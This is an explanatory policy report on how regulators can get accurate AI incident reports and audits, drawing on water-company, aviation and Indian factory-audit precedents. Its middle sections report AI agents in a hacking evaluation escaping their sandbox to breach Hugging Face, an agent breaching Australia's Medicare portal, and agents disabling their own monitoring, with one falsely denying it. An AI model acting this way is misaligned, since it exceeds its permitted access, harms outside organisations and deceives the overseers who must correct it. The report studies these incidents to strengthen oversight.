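Rapid change makes old results less useful even within one company. When a test becomes too easy, the developer replaces it. OpenAI has rebuilt its set of hacking puzzles and repeatedly added to its simulated networks. It had good reasons, but each change prevents direct comparison with earlier results. Investigators of Edison, by contrast, had seven years of injury records that measured the same thing. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had released a more capable model within six months. By the time an authority decides whether a developer tested a model properly, few people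 may still use that model.

AI developers are easier to check than water companies in one respect. A water company has no commercial reason to publicize its spills, but an AI developer advertises its models' abilities, including some of the dangerous ones. A company that reports weak hacking skills to a regulator can't easily boast to customers about how well the same model finds security flaws. Google's critics noticed the Deep Think update because Google had published an impressive score. This check works only for abilities that customers want, so it doesn't cover a model's tendency to deceive. It may also miss models that a developer keeps for its own use, since the developer has no need to advertise them.

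The largest difference is what happens after a false report is discovered. Edison had to return the rewards it had collected, and Ofwat could estimate how much Southern Water had saved. Repayment works in such cases because a formula based the money on the reported figures. No formula sets what a developer earns by releasing a model three months early, so a court would have to estimate it. Repayment would also do nothing for people killed with a weapon that the model had helped to make, and no order can recall a model's files once thieves have copied them. Sewage in a river does lasting damage too, but the regulator can usually make the company repair the works before the next year's figures are due. The laws on frontier AI are aimed at catastrophes, so an accurate report is most useful before the release.

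## Incidents that are reported late or not at all

A regulator can easily tell when a test report is missing, because the developer has released a model without a system card. Missing incident reports are harder to notice, because no public release signals that one is due. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, the evidence may exist only in the company's own logs. In that case, if the company stays silent, the regulator can't tell that anything happened and has no reason to ask.

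A low number of reports can therefore mean safety or silence. The number that reaches the regulator is

$$R = N \times d \times c \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of incidents that happened, $d$ the share that the company detects, $c$ the share of those that it classifies as reportable, and $s$ the share of those that it submits. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, detects nine and reports all nine. Another has 40, but its monitoring is poor, so it detects only eight and reports all eight. The second developer looks slightly safer despite having four times as many incidents, and neither has hidden anything. A regulator who rewarded low counts would be paying developers not to look, much as Edison's bonuses encouraged workers not to mention their injuries.

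### Southern Water's late reports

Even where the duty to report is clear, evidence of how much harm an incident did can be lost when the report is late. Southern Water, which had earlier manipulated its sewage sampling, returned to court in July 2026 over two pumping stations on the Kent coast, Margate and Broadstairs. It had pleaded guilty to 13 offences: nine discharges of untreated sewage, one failure to keep a standby pump, and three failures to report discharges properly (Johnson, 2026, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson*). The company's permits required it to notify the Environment Agency as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of an automatic warning of an emergency overflow.

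In July 2019, after heavy rain, an alarm failed and about 11,500 cubic metres of untreated sewage flowed into the sea from Margate. Southern Water contacted the agency about eight hours after its control centre learned of the problem. By the time the company gave an effective notification, 32 hours and two tidal cycles had passed. Later monitoring suggested that sewage had reached the coast only at low concentrations, but the delay made that estimate very uncertain.

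The Environment Agency argued that the harm was significant. The judge accepted that the late report might partly explain why nobody had direct evidence of sewage on the beach. But he had to apply the criminal standard of proof, and the available evidence supported only a minor, local effect. He therefore put the spill in the lower harm category, which led to a fine of £604,167 instead of the £1,637,500 that would have followed from the next category up. Nobody can now say whether prompt sampling would have found worse pollution, but the late report may have saved the company about £1 million.

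A second late report, in August 2020, affected the agency's records. The agency initially put the discharges from both sites in its category 3, but said it might have chosen the more serious category 2 if it had known all the facts. The judge still found significant harm in this case. Southern Water dismissed the employee who had failed to notify the agency.

The three reporting offences added nothing to the total fine of £7,127,083. The judge, Johnson, set one fine for each event to avoid punishing the company twice, and did not raise it where a reporting offence accompanied the spill. This follows an ordinary sentencing principle, but it gives companies only a weak incentive to report on time. The judge did count the company's self-reporting of some incidents in its favour, along with its efforts to limit the damage.

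### What AI developers must report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian act, it is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
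- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Most of this definition requires that someone was hurt or that damage exceeded the act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Only the clause on deception clearly covers a near miss.

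The states' deadlines differ more than their definitions. The New York details below come from the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois details come from the bill the Illinois General Assembly considered.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | has facts that support a reasonable belief |
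| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The "reasonable belief" wording makes it harder for a developer to delay by prolonging its investigation, since it must report before it is certain. But no deadline starts until the developer knows something about an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can miss an incident altogether and still meet every deadline.

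The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly. Its definition includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most advanced models must report one "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 for several other harms. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline is five days after the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

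### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first major test of these rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 21 July and added to it the following week. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off to measure the models' full ability. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server.

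The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, then copied the answers from its database. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

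Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, as TechCentral.ie reports, five days before OpenAI publicly confirmed that its models were responsible. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI claimed to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, days later. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff had noticed something odd on their network without realising how far it went. The difference would matter under a law that counts its reporting deadline from the time of discovery.

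In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged warning signs from weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found that its training might have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. If a rule had required OpenAI to report near misses, a regulator might have learned of those signs before the breach.

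### Outside the duty to report

California concluded that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was nowhere near the $1 billion in the law's definition. The definition's clause on deception could be argued to apply, because the models got round OpenAI's controls. But they did so by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously a deceptive technique, and the state would also have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. On the state's reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion.

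A less dramatic case fits the definition better. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied having weakened the monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The deception concerned the developer's monitoring and happened during ordinary work rather than in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI is the first to judge whether it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot find out whether the company filed one. The state's first summary of incidents, due from January 2027, will be anonymised.

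Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have approved his earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack would have had a much better chance of qualifying. A developer could still have argued that the risk had not increased, but the absence of injuries would not have been enough to avoid reporting.

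OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it originally opposed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of these incidents covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack, but not a model taking over OpenAI's own systems or switching off its monitoring, which may be better warnings of a serious loss of control. Changing the definition matters more than extending the law to training. Reports under SB 53 already cover whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so the main obstacle to reporting is the level of harm the law requires.

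The position in Europe is less clear. A model that hacks another company seems to fit the EU code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). If so, OpenAI may have missed a European duty that had no equivalent in California. But Benifei may not know what the company filed in confidence, and OpenAI published its account five days after Hugging Face's announcement, which may have been within the deadline. In any case, the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules when the attack happened.

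### The Medicare portal and the other incidents

In June, the month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

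The three-month gap does not by itself prove that OpenAI concealed the breach. If its staff found the breach in September while reviewing old logs, the main failure was in monitoring. If they knew in June, they left a government unaware of a hole in its own system for three months. The American state laws would have helped little in either case. The breach caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it probably fell below their thresholds. Developers also send the ordinary incident reports under these laws to state authorities, and the provisions on those reports do not require them to notify the organisation their model attacked.

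Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. When California sued the company on 16 November, Xinhua reports, the state alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, at most about a third.

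The comparison is damaging, but it does not show that OpenAI broke a reporting rule. SB 53 does not require developers to publish incidents, even serious ones. Many of the 80 may have been trivial, such as an agent reaching a website it should not have. The public can't judge this because nobody has published a description of each one. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the California Attorney General, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

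OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. He also said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Constantin partly supports this, reporting that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. A company that publishes 27 incidents may be more candid than a rival that publishes two, or it may have had more incidents, and readers can't tell which from the counts alone.

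No court has yet ruled on California's allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring, which the state brought under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Getting information through legal action is slower than receiving an incident report. The Attorney General served a subpoena on 30 September, more than two months after the attack, and was still complaining of missing details in November. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded transparency from the company.

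### Punishing incidents or learning of them

The lawsuit also shows why a developer might hesitate to tell the state more. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and the state put it in the introduction to its complaint. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, but it does not bar the state from using them to build a case. A cautious lawyer at another developer might advise the company to define "loss of control" narrowly and keep fewer records. But if California had ignored an attack on another company, developers would have had less reason to prevent the next one.

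Aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach to Dulles airport. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

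The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System works in three steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes a mistake or hazard to NASA.
2. NASA's analysts may call for details, then remove names and anything else that would identify the person.
3. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and adds reports to a public database.

If the FAA discovers a violation by other means, it can still record the violation, but it will normally waive a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must separately notify investigators of accidents. Confidential reporting therefore adds to compulsory reporting, mostly by bringing in near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about.

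There is good evidence that people report more incidents when they are given confidentiality and protection from punishment. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to give aviation staff both. Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year of the new system, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Incidents cannot have increased 65-fold in a year, so most of the extra reports must have been about events that controllers would previously have kept quiet or not thought worth reporting. The effect of the protection is hard to isolate, however, because the change in the law came with a campaign to encourage reporting.

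It is much harder to show that confidential reporting prevents crashes. Fatal airline accidents in the United States have become far rarer since 1976, but in that time airliners also gained better engines, ground-proximity alarms and collision-warning systems. NASA also cautions that its reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to file them. The reports are good for finding hazards, but a regulator should not use the number of reports as an outcome metric.

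The pilot reporting scheme is a weaker model for AI developers. Pilots have a personal reason to want hazards fixed, since they are on the plane. A developer may lose little from an incident compared with what it would lose by slowing down. There are also thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so an anonymous report may still be easy to trace. Finally, the scheme protects individuals who made honest mistakes, whereas leaving known weaknesses in a test environment is a company's business decision.

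The most transferable part is treating near misses separately from harm. An AI regulator could let developers report contained escapes to a body that cannot punish them, and limit how prosecutors may use those reports. This would bring in far more reports than SB 53's definition does, and someone would have to sort through them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. Developers would still face a compulsory deadline for reporting attacks that reach outsiders, and would have to tell the victim as well as the state. Hugging Face could contain its intrusion because its own staff caught it, but the Australian government had to wait for OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare breach.

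## Who chooses, pays and informs the auditor

Hugging Face and the Australian government both depended on OpenAI to explain what its agents had done. A third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a company's claims and records against a stated standard, would reduce that dependence because an auditor can examine logs and test results that never reach a regulator. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, and even a strict auditor can miss a problem if the company decides what to disclose. The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India.

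### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

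The court had foreseen the conflict of interest and added several safeguards:

- each audit team had to meet technical standards and renew its certificate every two years;
- a team could audit at most 15 factories a year;
- a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row;
- an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and its reports on other factories could become void.

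The audits did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and factory owners told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Because the regulator did not act on the audits, industry went to court to abolish them, but lost.

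### What the reform changed

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system among all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that they found eligible for these audits. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts.

1. Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each factory by lot, and the factory had to use it.
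2. Central payment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a pool of money raised for the study. This covered the average cost of a real audit and left a small profit.
3. Back-checks. A back-check is a second, independent measurement made to test whether an auditor's first one was accurate. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
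4. Pay for accuracy. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the back-checks earned more.

For the fourth part, the researchers calculated for each pollutant $p$

$$\Delta_p = \frac{a_p - b_p}{\sigma_p}$$

where $a_p$ is the auditor's reading, $b_p$ the back-check reading and $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged the results for water and for air, then averaged those two figures. An accurate auditor scores close to zero. A score of −0.5 means that the auditor's readings were half a standard deviation too low. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

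### The effect on reports and on pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning their auditors. About 29% of those audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, probably because a very low reading would have drawn more attention. Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

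Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more truthfully at the factories where the reform applied, so the improvement came from the terms of the work and not simply from attracting more honest auditors.

The 29% may overstate how often auditors lied. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, so an honest auditor could have recorded a lower reading than an unannounced back-check. American counties similarly had cleaner air on monitored days. Advance notice can't easily explain the gap between the two groups, though, because both scheduled their audits in the same way. Factories that expected a truthful auditor had more reason to clean up for the visit, which would make the reform look less effective than it was.

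About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories again. Factories under the reform polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. An accurate report exposed these plants to the most severe punishment, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Truthful audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had seldom punished anyone.

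### What the experiment cannot separate

Every factory in the reformed group got every reform, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers found some evidence that pay for accuracy improved reports further in the second year, but they had not randomised its timing.

They argued that each part depended on the others. Higher fees alone would fail because a factory could add a bribe and nobody would notice. With back-checks alone, a lenient auditor would still attract customers. An auditor assigned by lot but paid too little to take samples would have to invent the results. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't justify expecting an 80% fall if a government adopts only one or two of the parts.

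The setting also helped, because the regulator could draw on dozens of certified audit firms (42 took part in the first year) and the firms were measuring physical quantities with standard equipment. The researchers raised the extra money for the study, but a permanent scheme would need a tax or a levy on the companies audited.

### Ofwat's reporters

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, used to require each water company to appoint a "reporter", usually an engineer from a consulting firm, to examine the figures in its annual return. Ofwat had to approve the appointment, and the reporter owed a duty to Ofwat even though the company paid. In the early 2010s Ofwat dropped the detailed annual return and the routine use of reporters because it wanted to reduce the cost of regulation and make company boards responsible for the accuracy of their own data.

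Southern Water submitted false customer-service figures even in years when reporters were in place. But company boards could fail too, as Southern Water's directors did when they accepted glowing monthly reports about its treatment works. It's unclear whether a reporter would have uncovered the manipulated sewage samples. A reporter who checked the paperwork would have found properly completed forms for days when no water left the works, and would have had to ask why there were so many of those days.

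### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits but will let them choose the auditor. A company that newly qualifies as a large frontier developer has 90 days before the duty begins. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other and that the fee can't depend on the result.

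| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reform | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, by lot | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer, whatever the result |
| Back-checks | None as a routine | A random 20% of readings | None in the law firms' accounts |
| Pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | None in the law firms' accounts |

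The Illinois rules resemble Gujarat's old safeguards more than its reform. Like those safeguards, they require competent auditors and try to keep them honest by regulating their relationship with the client. A ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from paying more for a favorable result, but the developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. The credit-rating industry has faced the same problem. In 2008 New York's attorney general made rating agencies agree to upfront payment, but the companies seeking ratings still chose who rated them.

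An AI auditor may have more to lose than an auditor in Gujarat. It would have only a few, well-known clients, and if it approved a developer whose model then caused a disaster, it might never work again. That risk should make it careful about obvious dangers, but gives it less reason to insist on a borderline finding, such as whether a developer followed its own procedure for deciding that a model was below a threshold.

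DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor's report must describe the developer's compliance or noncompliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. Other firms describe the scope more broadly, as compliance with the whole act. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, the area where Southern Water and Edison were weakest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If the state gets only the redacted version, it will know little more than the public about why an auditor reached its conclusion.

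### Adapting the Gujarat reform to AI

Illinois could copy some of the reform fairly easily by collecting a levy from large developers, then appointing and paying the auditors itself. An auditor would then have no reason to please the company, although it might still want to please the state. The state could choose auditors directly, since drawing names by lot would add little while only a few auditors are qualified.

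Back-checks are harder to apply to AI audits because much of the work is judgement. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest auditors may disagree over whether a developer gave enough thought to a risk. A second team could repeat only narrower parts of the audit, such as rerunning a random fifth of the evaluations on the same version of the model with the same settings, or counting the excluded runs in the logs. A government body that tests models itself could do this work.

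The depth of an audit matters as well as the auditor's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A regulator could use these levels to specify which kind of audit it wants, since "independent audit" can mean anything from reading a company's documents to months of work inside it. But even in a deep audit, an auditor that the developer can dismiss has a reason to be lenient.

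### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Another design, used in the proposed FRONTIER Act, relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses to certify or audit AI developers. One argument for private verification is that government is short of experts, and a private body can offer salaries closer to those in industry. It can also replace an outdated test within weeks, whereas an agency may need a formal rule change. Several competing verifiers might find better methods than a single official inspectorate.

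But verifiers may compete on leniency. If developers choose among them, the strictest will lose business to the others, and a licence prevents this only if the government is willing to revoke it. Gujarat could also revoke an auditor's certificate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. In accounting, the United States created an oversight body in 2002 that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. This body supervises auditors more closely, but the companies still hire and pay them.

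Licensed verifiers would not avoid the problem if the government only approved a list of names. The government could also assign verifiers to developers, or test their accuracy by giving several of them the same model with a known flaw and revoking the licence of any that missed it. Such a test would work something like a back-check, and would not require agreement about how dangerous the model was overall.

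Mandatory insurance would assign the checking to insurers, who lose money if they do it badly. A developer would need a policy covering harm from its models before it could release them, and the insurer would inspect the developer to set the premium. A lenient insurer would win customers but have to pay for their accidents. Mandatory insurance is attractive for moderate, frequent losses, such as data breaches by AI agents, because insurers can learn from the claims.

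Insurance suits catastrophes less well. Insurers have no record of claims to base prices on, and an insurer's loss is limited by the policy or by its own bankruptcy. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident causes $50 billion in damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the remaining $49 billion. The laws on frontier AI mainly target losses of that kind, so insurance looks more useful as a supplement to audits than as a replacement.

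### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

The most extensive outside checks in AI have been voluntary. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, has examined several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, including one on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its experience shows what an auditor can find when the company gives it access but little money.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, so METR could judge what the public was missing. METR considered the redactions justified on balance and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. For the Opus 4.6 report in early 2026, METR (2026) again saw the full text and assessed Anthropic's five redactions against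 four published criteria, including their scope.

The next review was much more critical. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. Evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

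METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it published two reviews, one of the original and one of the anticipated revision. It recommended that people read the review of the original, which kept the original mistakes on the record. A company that can revise its report before anyone sees the criticism will look more reliable than it was.

Also in early 2026, METR carried out a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could redact material or withdraw from the assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The right to withdraw gives a company much the same power that a Gujarat factory had over its auditor, even if no company uses it.

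### From a veto to desks in the office

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. METR worked only from the company's internal report of August 2026 and called its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after the company's comments but changed none of its conclusions.

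The record is reassuring, but it can't show how much the veto mattered. Reviewers who know a company can block publication may soften criticism without being asked, and the public might never learn of a blocked review.

Anthropic gave up the veto for an arrangement it announced on 15 October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. The METR team would see that material and share its reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices.

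The terms were better on paper than before. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

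Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, which makes it sound somewhat stronger than it is. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank examiner works for a public authority with legal power to demand records and can't be removed by the bank.

Anthropic has little direct financial hold over METR, which took no payment for the research assessment it published in November. Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of use of its AI models), which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a fee from any one developer. But it does need access to companies, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future. Its position is therefore a little like that of a Gujarat auditor hoping for repeat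 business.

### A research speed-up just below two

Employee-like access matters most where a company's public statements are true but incomplete. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which the company was less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also called it "plausible" there that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the report's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

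The factor of 2 matters because it appears in Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" has two conditions:

- the company observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research;
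- the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

The research speed-up and the rate at which models improve are different quantities, because staff can run experiments faster without finding better ideas. But the two are similar enough that a reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably conclude that the threshold was some way off.

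The public sentence is hard to call false, because the company's best estimate was below 2 and it leaned towards a lower figure. But the sentence is equally consistent with speed-ups of 1.3 and 1.97, and it omits the uncertainty, which a regulator would most want to know. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nothing in the published record shows that Anthropic chose the wording to mislead, and an outsider who had read only the public version would have had no reason to question it.

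METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

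### What METR concluded about the pace of research

This finding comes from a broader METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

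Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

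METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR considered very loose evidence. An employee can set up an experiment in an hour and still wait days for the model to train.

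An auditor limited to testing released models would have missed some of the strongest evidence that AI progress was accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the scores of public models alone could support the view that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that view much harder to defend. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

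### The November redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. This broad right may come from earlier terms, since METR had begun the work two months before the company announced its narrower categories. METR could give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

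METR listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than silent omission because readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5 from the same data.

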